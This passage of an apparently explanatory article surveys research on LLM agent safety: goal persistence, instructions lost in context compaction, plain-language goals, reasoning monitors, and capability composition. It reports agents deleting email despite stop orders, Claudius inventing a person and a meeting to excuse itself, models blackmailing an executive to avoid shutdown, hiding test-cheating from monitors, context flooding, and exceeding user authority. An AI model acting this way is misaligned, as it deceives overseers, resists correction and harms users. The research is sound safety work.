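These experiments used only two opposing goals, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The goal stayed in the system prompt throughout, so the results show how well a model follows a goal it still receives. They don't show whether a harness will keep supplying the goal for weeks.

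### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a longer task, running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the system prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Project Vend*, they told the model that it owned a vending machine and instructed it to "generate profits". The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had tools for keeping notes on things like cash flow, because the shop's full history would not have fitted into the context.

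The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave one away. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then offered them again within days.

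Claudius had an explicit instruction to make a profit, but customers kept talking it out of acting on that instruction. Anthropic suggested that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, a trained disposition overrode the stored goal in individual conversations. Claudius may instead have brought back the discount codes because of a memory failure, since Anthropic also reported substantial problems with learning and memory.

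The notes could also be false. Over two days Claudius invented an Andon Labs employee and claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. It then wrote in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. It used this meeting to explain its behaviour, then went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which it had trained to run a shop. The business continued under the new models, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. The improvement can't be credited to the models alone, because Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, its prompt required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and the staff had begun to tire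 of haggling.

Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes chatted all night, moving from business to "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic tightened their prompts. Fixed procedures worked better, as did a separate agent that handled only custom merchandise. These results give some support to Drexler's idea of bounded roles, although persistent goals still drove the agents in this business.

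### Why a goal can outlast its limits

The server agent saved both the $200 limit and the promise to ask first. If it had written only the limit into MEMORY.md and the scheduled job, the software would have restated the limit every three hours, but the promise would have existed only in a single message. When the harness later summarised the conversation to save space (called compaction), the promise would have survived only if the summary included it. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a rule left out of one is unlikely to return.

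Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described a case like this on 23 February 2026. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she said she had asked OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails. Her screenshots show that she asked what was happening at 6:00 p.m. and ordered it to stop three times over the next three minutes, while it kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

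According to Yue, her real inbox was much larger than the test inbox she had used for weeks and triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* noted that she had given this restriction only in the chat, whereas text in MEMORY.md survives compaction.

Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. She had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and wrote that she might have missed something and hadn't worked out that part. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new orders, which may have waited in OpenClaw's queue until the current run ended. Readers told her that sending just "stop" triggers a built-in OpenClaw command, but each of her orders contained other words. Afterwards the agent reported that it had saved her restriction to memory as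 a hard rule.

Wang and colleagues re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails, and the same instruction not to act without approval. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, when the researchers sent a short message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. The summary had omitted the restriction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. In one session, the summary omitted the restriction and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Even with the restriction repeated after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

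The same thing happens in longer and more realistic work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a program and included three rules against cheating in the first message. The first summary left out about one rule on average, and by the tenth, about two were missing, even though the harness's instructions were specifically to keep any constraints in summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out nearly all three. Losing the rules did not start the cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first summary.

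Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost about 6% of users' instructions on what to build, but about 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the last two kinds of instruction. The agent can also recover much of its progress by rereading its files, while an instruction from the conversation may exist nowhere else. A developer who looks only at task scores may not notice the loss. Among the models that compacted regularly, more frequent compaction barely changed the scores of the two with the largest context windows.

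Estimates of the loss vary widely. Summaries kept 81% of all the instructions in those real sessions, but only 17% of the constraints that Wang and colleagues inserted into long transcripts. They mostly used smaller open models, and their constraints often had little to do with the surrounding text. In *Governance Decay* (2026), the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction, and depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which one acted on it. An attacker can also cause the loss deliberately. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes "context flooding", in which someone keeps up a harmless conversation until the safety rules drop out of the context, then makes a malicious request.

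One remedy is to store rules as durably as goals. Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out constraints from the user's messages and keep them in a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints then survived. But a model can still break a rule it receives. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails without approval in two of the 25 sessions whose summaries had kept the restriction. An approval step that the harness enforces doesn't depend on the summary.

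## Whether goals written in plain language make agents safer

The operator of the server agent can open MEMORY.md and read what her agent is working towards. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that this makes agents built around language models much safer than earlier kinds of AI. They considered how likely people are to lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an agent that could make and carry out complex long-term plans for many different goals, and so bring about human extinction or something comparably bad. They set aside the danger of someone deliberately using AGI to cause a catastrophe.

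### The argument

Their examples included Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 on GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant had a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals. The software recorded each inhabitant's observations as sentences, and the model scored them for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the next day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him.

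The argument has four premises:

1. The agent stores its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences that people can read.
2. The harness makes those sentences guide what the agent does.
3. This removes or greatly reduces three problems in making AI safe: reward misspecification, goal misgeneralisation and uninterpretability.
4. Catastrophe becomes less likely as these problems shrink, and developers will probably build AGI in this way.

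The agents don't need to have real beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely only on agents behaving as if they had them.

**Reward misspecification** occurs when the formula that scores an AI system during training doesn't capture what its designers want. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over. In another, a system learning a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. With a language agent, the designer can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model like GPT-4 doesn't interpret that as flipping a brick over.

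**Goal misgeneralisation** can happen even when the scoring is right. The system learns a different goal that earned the same rewards in training, and the difference appears only in new surroundings. One system learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. In a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to take only the keys it needs, because its model understands what keys are for. If two features always occur together, such as a colour and a shape, the operator can tell the agent which one matters.

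**Uninterpretability** means that people can't work out why a system produces its outputs. A neural network's parameters don't correspond neatly to things in the world, and one artificial neuron may respond to both dogs and cars. A language agent still contains such a network. But human brains are neural networks too, and people predict each other's actions from beliefs and desires without examining neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think people can do the same with an agent whose beliefs and desires are written in plain language.

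They concede that an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, might keep mining even after discovering an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They reply that a person might do the same, and that the agent would at least leave a readable account of its reasons.

### How much the risk would fall

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantified the conclusion by starting from estimates that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made in 2021. Each probability assumes that AGI exists and that the steps above it in the table have happened, so multiplying the probabilities gives the total risk.

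| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Total | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Plain-language goals lower the top two figures because an operator can state both the aim and limits such as "Do not harm humans". The third figure is also lower because the agent's plans are readable, so people or a weaker AI system could spot an agent that plans to seek power and switch it off.

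The sizes of the reductions are illustrations, not measurements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise the effect as roughly one order of magnitude, but the table's two versions cut the risk by factors of about 200 and 5. The figures also include their guess about how widely developers will adopt language agents.

### Herd's case, and his second thoughts

Seth Herd, who studied human thought with neural network models for about 23 years before turning to AI safety, reached a similar view in spring 2023, within weeks of Auto-GPT's release. He expected software built around language models to quickly raise the models' effective intelligence and to change the problem of aligning AI, or getting its goals to match what people want. It frightened him that anyone would be able to start an agent, but he thought people could follow what agents were doing because they would take their goals and reason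 in English. He also warned that an agent might misinterpret its starting goal or lose track of it among subgoals.

In *My research agenda and work*, Herd (2026) calls his early work on such software "largely wrong about speed and ordering". Auto-GPT and similar programs did not quickly become useful, and models improved first through training in step-by-step reasoning. He still expects developers to align agents partly through prompts, and points out that coding agents already keep lists of goals and periodically insert the current one into the context. But he now treats alignment as a property of the whole system, with the underlying model's alignment as an important part. He thinks people can probably align such agents until they are about as competent and autonomous as a human, but that "it gets really dicey" after that.

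### Goals that are in no file

The premise that an agent stores its desires as readable sentences is true of OpenClaw as far as it goes. The trouble is that the files may be incomplete. In *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* (2025), Herd lists where an agent's goals can come from:

- training to predict human text
- later training, for example on human ratings or on tasks
- the developer's system prompt
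- the user's prompts
- prompt injections
- the agent's own step-by-step reasoning
- changes in how the agent interprets a goal as it learns

The server agent's operator wrote only the user's prompts and some of the standing instructions. She could read every file in the workspace and still learn little about what training put into the model. An agent's interpretation of a goal can also change without any edit to the text. If an agent came to believe that "person" covers AI agents, it would interpret a rule about protecting people as protecting AI agents too. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, expects this to matter more as agents accumulate beliefs during use.

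Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated part of this objection. They imagined a future model, GPT-10, that had developed its own aims and planned a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly served them. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it would have no reason to mislead anyone and wouldn't know how its answers would affect what the agent does. The model's parameters also don't change while the agent runs, so to follow a long-term plan it would have to write the plan into the agent's memory, where people could find it.

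The claim about the model's information is out of date. A model can infer from OpenClaw's prompt that it is running an agent, and Anthropic trains Claude for that use. The claim about memory is stronger, but an early critic pointed out a gap. If a model produces the same plan whenever it reads a certain context, it doesn't need to save the plan, because it will produce it again on the next call. This can happen without any scheming, as it did when the shopkeeping agent Claudius repeatedly offered discounts.

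A model may also come to question the goal in its prompt. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, points out that developers train models to ask why they are pursuing a subgoal, since this keeps long tasks on course. An agent that keeps asking will reach the operator's goal, which differs from the subgoals below it only in its label. The model might conclude that its purpose is to follow instructions, and continue with the task. It might also decide that a script that keeps inserting goals into its context is interfering with it. As of September 2025, Herd had searched for experiments that tested this directly and found none, so it remains a hypothesis.

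Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested precautions. Developers could keep a familiar model such as GPT-4 for the reasoning and improve the agent's memory and tools instead. They could have GPT-4 grade a stronger model's plans for danger, or let an agent act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. Operators now routinely put the newest models into their agents rather than keeping to familiar ones. Developers have made more use of plan checks. Herd proposed in 2023 that a separate copy of the model review each plan before the agent carries it out, and he regards the automatic modes in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex as minimal versions of this. He expects that a highly intelligent model could get around such a review.

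### Whether the written text drives the agent

Goals stored in plain language make an agent safer only if the agent acts on them. One reader of the argument imagined a version of BabyAGI whose software saves the opposite of each task and reverses it on loading, so that anyone reading the task list would be misled. The two philosophers replied that every harness has some rule linking stored text to action, and that an investigator can recover it by studying the harness.

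That works for code, but not for what the model does with the text. In the experiments on goal drift and compaction, some models kept following a goal after the researchers had replaced it, and an agent sometimes broke a rule that was still in its context. So stored text strongly influences most models, but how strongly depends on the model and the rest of the context.

A related doubt concerns plans and explanations that the model writes itself. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would produce a chain of reasoning for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the prompts inside a language agent would not be biased in this way, and that GPT-4 didn't make the mistake when they tried similar prompts on it.

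Neither reply has held up well. Agents read emails and web pages from people with their own aims, and Arike and colleagues used such emails to push agents off their goals. Newer models also often omit from their written reasoning hints that changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

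The same researchers trained models in environments where an illegitimate shortcut earned a high score. The models learned to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. If an agent's reasoning leaves out what influenced its decisions, the plan it saves may leave it out too.

Multiple-choice questions are an unfavourable test, though, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Agents doing long tasks have to write out their reasoning, so the record is more informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and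 60% when it saw only the actions.

They then tried penalising the model when the monitor found evidence of cheating in its reasoning. With heavy training of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Readable reasoning is therefore useful evidence as long as developers don't train the model to make that reasoning look good.

A saved plan also becomes part of the model's input when the harness loads it into the next call, whereas an explanation may have no effect on what the agent does. An auditor can edit the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, which is a better test than asking the agent for its reasons.

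### A readable goal and a blackmail email

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several companies as agents that could read and send a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the system prompt gave the agent the harmless goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the inbox that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the agent down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

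Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. None of the models resorted to blackmail in the simplest control tests, where the agent faced no threat and no conflict over its goal. Adding explicit rules, such as one against using personal information as leverage, reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

An operator who audited this agent's stored goal would have found nothing wrong with it. The danger came from the means the model chose and from how it reacted to the threat of replacement. Reading the goal wouldn't have been enough, and a written side constraint wasn't enough either, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on both.

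The results give more support to their claim about readable plans. Many of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but then argued for it, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have stopped the email. The reasoning also helped to predict behaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

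The researchers built the scenario to leave the agent few other ways to protect its goal, and they knew of no such case in real use. The models date from the first half of 2025. The figures therefore don't show how often a deployed agent would blackmail anyone, but one well-designed counterexample is enough to show that a harmless sentence in a goal file doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour. Herd points out that inventing a harmful subgoal to serve a given goal, as these agents did, is a different failure from replacing that goal.

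### Training models as agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. They recommended that each new investment go to language agents. The contrast depended on the model supplying common sense and the harness supplying the goal.

Even in 2023 the division was not clear-cut, since their own examples of the problems include language models. They cite evidence that models trained on human approval learn to tell users what they want to hear, which is a case of reward misspecification. They also report that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. It had apparently learned to be helpful regardless of harm, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation. A harness built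 around such a model has the same faults, however clearly the operator words the goal.

Companies now also train models by reinforcement learning on long agent tasks. Critics warned of this when the argument first appeared, saying it would make language agents more like AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a 2016 match looked like a mistake to expert commentators but helped it win. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had allowed for reinforcement learning only in separate modules for narrow skills. When the underlying model itself learns from scored tasks, the scoring can be wrong, as it was for the boat and, more recently, for the model that cheated on OpenAI's programming tasks.

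Such training also makes models stick to the task they receive, since a model that abandons it gets no reward. Herd argues that this gives limited protection. Training discourages changing goals only when the model tries to do so, so it stops building resistance once the attempts stop. The model is left with just enough resistance for the situations that came up in training, and a stronger reason to change goals during use could overcome it.

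The most serious objection to the argument that plain-language goals make agents safer is that the model provider still has to design a reward formula, and the operator can't inspect the result. The operator does benefit from no longer having to design one herself.

### Attackers and malicious owners

If English sentences can set an agent's goal, an attacker who gets a sentence into the context can try to change that goal. An early reader asked the two philosophers why their argument included so little about attacks on the underlying model. They agreed that security matters, but considered it equally valuable for any kind of AI. That is true of stolen passwords but less convincing for prompt injection, which exploits the feature they praise. A language agent takes direction from ordinary text, so it can mistake a stranger's text for its owner's.

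An agent's owner may also have harmful goals, like the user who told Auto-GPT to destroy humanity. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that if plain-language goals make agents easier to control, they also make it easier for malicious people to control them. He weighed benefits such as better cancer detection against harms such as cyberattacks and wider surveillance, and concluded that such agents would probably do more harm than good.

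Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that malicious use is a serious risk and that there may be a trade-off between reducing it and reducing misalignment. But he argues that cancer detection and surveillance will advance with computer vision and better language models whether or not anyone solves alignment. Most entries on Yum's list therefore apply in both cases, and the comparison should consider only how much easier alignment changes each outcome. Yum also left out the catastrophe that the strategy is meant to prevent, an AGI that escapes human control. Yum had suggested that misaligned systems often produce harmless nonsense, such as comically bad translations, but people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of agents that competently pursue unintended aims.

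The reply succeeds against Yum's conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite one. Showing that plain-language goals make the world safer overall would require an estimate of how much they add to misuse, which Kirk-Giannini doesn't attempt. The original argument is unaffected because it concerned only loss of control.

### What is left of the estimate

The premise that goals are stored in readable form holds for the goals people write down, but not for the dispositions that come with the model. The premise that stored text guides action holds for most models most of the time. Of the three problems, uninterpretability has eased the most, because monitors that read an agent's reasoning catch misbehaviour they would otherwise miss. Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation are now largely problems for the model provider during training, rather than for the operator.

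As a rough check, suppose plain-language goals did not help at all in building safe systems, so the top two probabilities in the table stayed at Carlsmith's 40% and 65%, and only the third fell because people could read the agents' plans. The total risk would then be about 1% with the large reduction and 4.9% with the modest one, instead of 0.05% and 1.9%. Most of the remaining reduction in risk would depend on agents continuing to reason in words that people can follow, and on somebody reading them.

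## Why safe parts can make an unsafe agent

The server agent can be unsafe even if the provider has tested its model, vendors have tested its email tool and its skill for the cloud service, and each part has passed. Much current testing assumes that safe parts make a safe agent, since providers evaluate their models but few developers publish safety tests of a whole agent. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, call this assumption "the compositionality myth".

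An agent built from safe parts can still be unsafe. The parts can do things together that none of them can do alone. An action that looks harmless can exceed what the user allowed. An always-on agent also acts so often that even rare errors are likely to happen eventually.

### Capabilities that combine

An agent that can both read private email and send messages can leak the email, but an agent that can do only one of these can't. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this kind of observation as a theorem.

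Spera describes an agent by its set of capabilities and the rules for combining them. Each rule lists capabilities that together make another one available. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent that starts with A could end up able to do. It contains A and every capability added by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

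The smallest counterexample needs three capabilities and one rule. With email as the illustration, it looks like this:

```
r = read private email
s = send messages to outsiders
k = leak private email            (forbidden)

rule: r and s together give k

cl({r})    = {r}                  safe
cl({s})    = {s}                  safe
cl({r, s}) = {r, s, k}            unsafe
```

Each part passes the check but the combination fails it, so no test that examines one part at a time can guarantee that the whole is safe. The problem arises only because the rule requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required just one, anything the combined agent could reach would already be within reach of one of its parts.

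Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine minor permissions into major ones. The theorem shows only that some combinations of safe parts are unsafe, not that most are. Spera examined 900 task records from two public benchmarks of tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step needing several capabilities at once. Such a step can be harmless. In Spera's example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. Spera also has a commercial interest in the methods through a provisional patent.

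*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this more directly. An agent preparing a summary for executives reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. It has permission for each of the four steps, but together they send the salaries outside the company. The researchers ran five models on 56 tasks designed to cause leaks and similar violations. Without protection, the attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. Because the tasks were attacks, these figures don't show how often ordinary work goes wrong in this way.

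The closure covers what an agent can do, which is much broader than what it will do. An operator who wants her agent to answer email has to let it read and send, so the agent is unsafe by Spera's test from the start, as a human secretary would be. On a default OpenClaw installation, the shell tool can probably both read private files and send them out, so it would fail the test even when checked alone. The theorem matters most to operators who have replaced the shell with several narrow tools and think they are safe because each tool is narrow.

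A complete list of parts doesn't show how they are arranged, and the arrangement can change the result. Bajaj and colleagues had four agents with fixed roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, take turns reviewing invented loan applications. With the same small Llama model in every role and the same instructions, approval rates ranged from 67% to more than 95% depending only on the order of the agents. Having the agents vote independently removed this variation, but the small model then approved about 98% of applicants, including nearly all of those with poor credit. These were older open models, and a committee of agents differs from a single agent with modules.

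### Actions beyond what the user allowed

If the server agent shuts down a colleague's machine, the command is the same text whether or not the operator approved it. Li and Zhao (2026) base their argument on this in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. Instructions for building a weapon are harmful whoever reads them, so a provider can train a model to recognise and refuse requests for them. But an action is often harmful because it uses authority the user didn't grant. Li and Zhao argue that the text the model receives doesn't include what authority the user granted, so training the model on text can't teach it to stay within that authority.

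Their paper is a position paper, and its evidence comes mainly from their own earlier studies. In the most relevant one, *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ordinary requests about email, online shopping and files. For many requests, a narrow skill or tool was enough but a broader one would also work. When models chose a skill, between 35.5% and 52.7% of their answers failed, mostly because they picked a more powerful skill than the request needed. When the researchers then assigned the right skill, supplied its full instructions and asked the models to choose tools, the failure rate was between 45.2% and 66.6%. It rose to at least 75% for every model when a broader tool was more convenient, for example because it didn't require the name of a particular folder.

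These rates overstate the danger because the models only named tools without running them, and because the second test counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as a failure, even a harmless extra one. The results also don't fit the theory perfectly, because the skill's instructions stated its limits in plain language. The models had that information in their context and still chose tools beyond those limits.

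In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of agents overstepping their authorization. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). More than a third of the oversteps came in tasks where overstepping did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so a test for such harm alone would have missed them.

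Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. But in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent consulted the user and still overstepped, it asked its first question only after the first overstep. The tasks came from known failures, so the overall overstepping rate of 19.2% is probably higher than the rate in everyday use.

Writing the limits down can help a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. The agent never went beyond its task when a paragraph in the prompt stated what the user consented to, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that paragraph. A short statement in the user's request may work better than limits inside a long skill document when a convenient alternative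 is at hand, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

Li and Zhao are right that a model can't respect a limit nobody has given it, but they go too far in concluding that training can't help. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Li and Zhao also rely on their earlier study, *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), in which some training against prompt injection made models worse at ordinary tasks. But that study used small models from 2023 and 2024, and one of the training methods did little damage.

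Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the stronger claim. They want agents to follow the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. The model would propose an action, and software outside the model would check it against the permissions the user granted, then allow it, narrow it or pass it to a person. The server agent could have permission to read billing figures and message its owner but not to stop machines, so a mistaken shutdown command would fail regardless of the model's reasoning.

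A harness can apply the same principle earlier, by controlling which tools the model receives. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool the model can see as temporary authority. The harness withholds risky tools, such as one that transfers money, until it has trusted evidence that the user has authorised their use.

Someone still has to specify what the agent is permitted to do, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem. An instruction such as "Keep the bill under $200" may or may not permit the agent to switch off an idle test machine. Deciding every such case in advance takes away some of the convenience the operator wanted from an agent, but granting broad permissions to avoid that work removes the protection.

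### Rare errors, repeated

A model that behaves well in 999 of 1,000 test cases looks very safe. But with OpenClaw's default heartbeat, an agent takes 1,440 turns in 30 days. If each turn has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1440 ≈ 0.76

or about 76%. The 0.1% is an assumption chosen for illustration. The result depends heavily on it:

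| Chance of a harmful error per turn | Expected errors in 30 days | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.44 | 76% |
| 0.01% | 0.144 | 13% |
| 0.001% | 0.0144 | 1.4% |

The number of turns is also uncertain. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a default job that waits until the agent is idle, skips the check if the owner has left the checklist explicitly empty, and can be limited to certain hours. Many heartbeats end without any action, so they offer few opportunities for harm. But the owner's messages and other scheduled jobs add turns, and a single turn can contain dozens of tool calls.

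The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "only a baseline", because agents sometimes recover from errors and because one error can make another more likely. A persistent agent can repeat a mistake by writing it into its memory and loading it again on the next turn. If harmful errors came in runs of ten but still averaged 0.1% of turns, there would be about 0.14 runs a month, and the chance of any harmful error in a month would fall from 76% to 13%. The expected number of errors would stay at 1.44 a month, so fewer months would have errors, but those months would have many more of them.

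Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with each combination of model, harness and reasoning effort. At an overstep rate of 19.2% per run, about 47% of the sets of three would include at least one overstep if the runs were independent. Only 24.3% did, presumably because some tasks led to an overstep nearly every time and others hardly ever did. An agent with a safe routine may therefore run for months without trouble, while one whose checklist contains an ambiguous instruction may overstep on many of its turns.

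Dependence can also make failure more likely than the simple formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22.2%, which fits a pattern of agents persisting in a wrong assumption. Three of the ten models tested still completed at least 79% of the longest tasks. These figures measure task completion rather than harm, and an agent that fails may do no damage.

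*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, a small improvement per step lets an already accurate model complete much longer tasks, and that models can also correct their own mistakes. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption, not an established law, and that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, for reasons researchers can't yet predict. This makes early detection valuable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* presents a model of repeated errors in which how long an agent keeps working depends mainly on how readily it detects and recovers from an error. In a set of 2,518 recorded runs, however, agents rarely caught their own errors.

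### What would restore a guarantee

The theorem's remedy is to check the assembled agent instead of its parts. Given the complete set of capabilities and rules, a computer can quickly work out the closure and check whether it contains anything forbidden. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves that this calculation is equivalent to evaluating a program in a simple form of Datalog, an established logic language, so existing tools can do it. Someone has to repeat the check whenever the agent gains a tool or skill, including one it writes for itself.

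The rules are hard to know. A capable model may find a use for a tool that its vendor never thought of, and the check covers only the combinations somebody has listed. The check also classifies as unsafe every agent that can both read private data and send messages, including agents that need to do both.

ChainCaps avoids this second problem by controlling where data may go. Jiang and colleagues placed a proxy between the agent and its tools, and the proxy attaches a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. If the salaries may appear only on the owner's screen and the industry figures may go anywhere, a summary of the two may appear only on the screen. The proxy therefore blocks the email, but the agent can still send other messages.

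Combining data in this way provably never adds a permitted destination. Unless someone grants an explicit exception, a message can go only to destinations that every source contributing to it allowed from the beginning. In tests, the proxy cut successful attacks to between 0% and 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. The proof assumes that all relevant data passes through the proxy and that people have described each tool and data source correctly. Shell scripts can break the first assumption by moving data without passing it through the proxy. In one comparison, the proxy blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% with naive descriptions.

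The proxy is an added module, so modules can make an agent safer as well as more dangerous. Approval steps can also make an agent safer. Qu and colleagues found far less overstepping in a harness that pauses for approval before continuing than in more permissive ones. Spera's closure can only grow as an agent gains capabilities, so a protective module has to be modelled as removing a rule, in this case the rule that reading and sending together make leaking possible.

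Enforcement outside the model also protects against repeated mistakes better than a lower error rate does. If the server agent's credentials don't allow it to stop machines, it can't stop one, however many turns it runs. For actions the operator wants to allow, such as buying extra capacity, she can cap the monthly total so that repeated mistakes can't exceed it. These limits don't prevent harm from the content of a permitted action, such as a false statement in an email the agent was allowed to send. The operator still depends on the model's behavior to avoid that kind of harm.

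## What experiments show when the same model is put in a harness

The operator relies on the model's training for honest emails and refusals of harmful requests. Providers mostly test that training by sending the model questions without a harness. To find out whether the results hold in an agent, researchers give the same model the same requests with and without a harness.

### Three general-purpose harnesses

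Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, made a large comparison of this kind, with six models and 60,112 scored answers. Most of the models answered about 2,600 test items directly and again in each of three simple harnesses:

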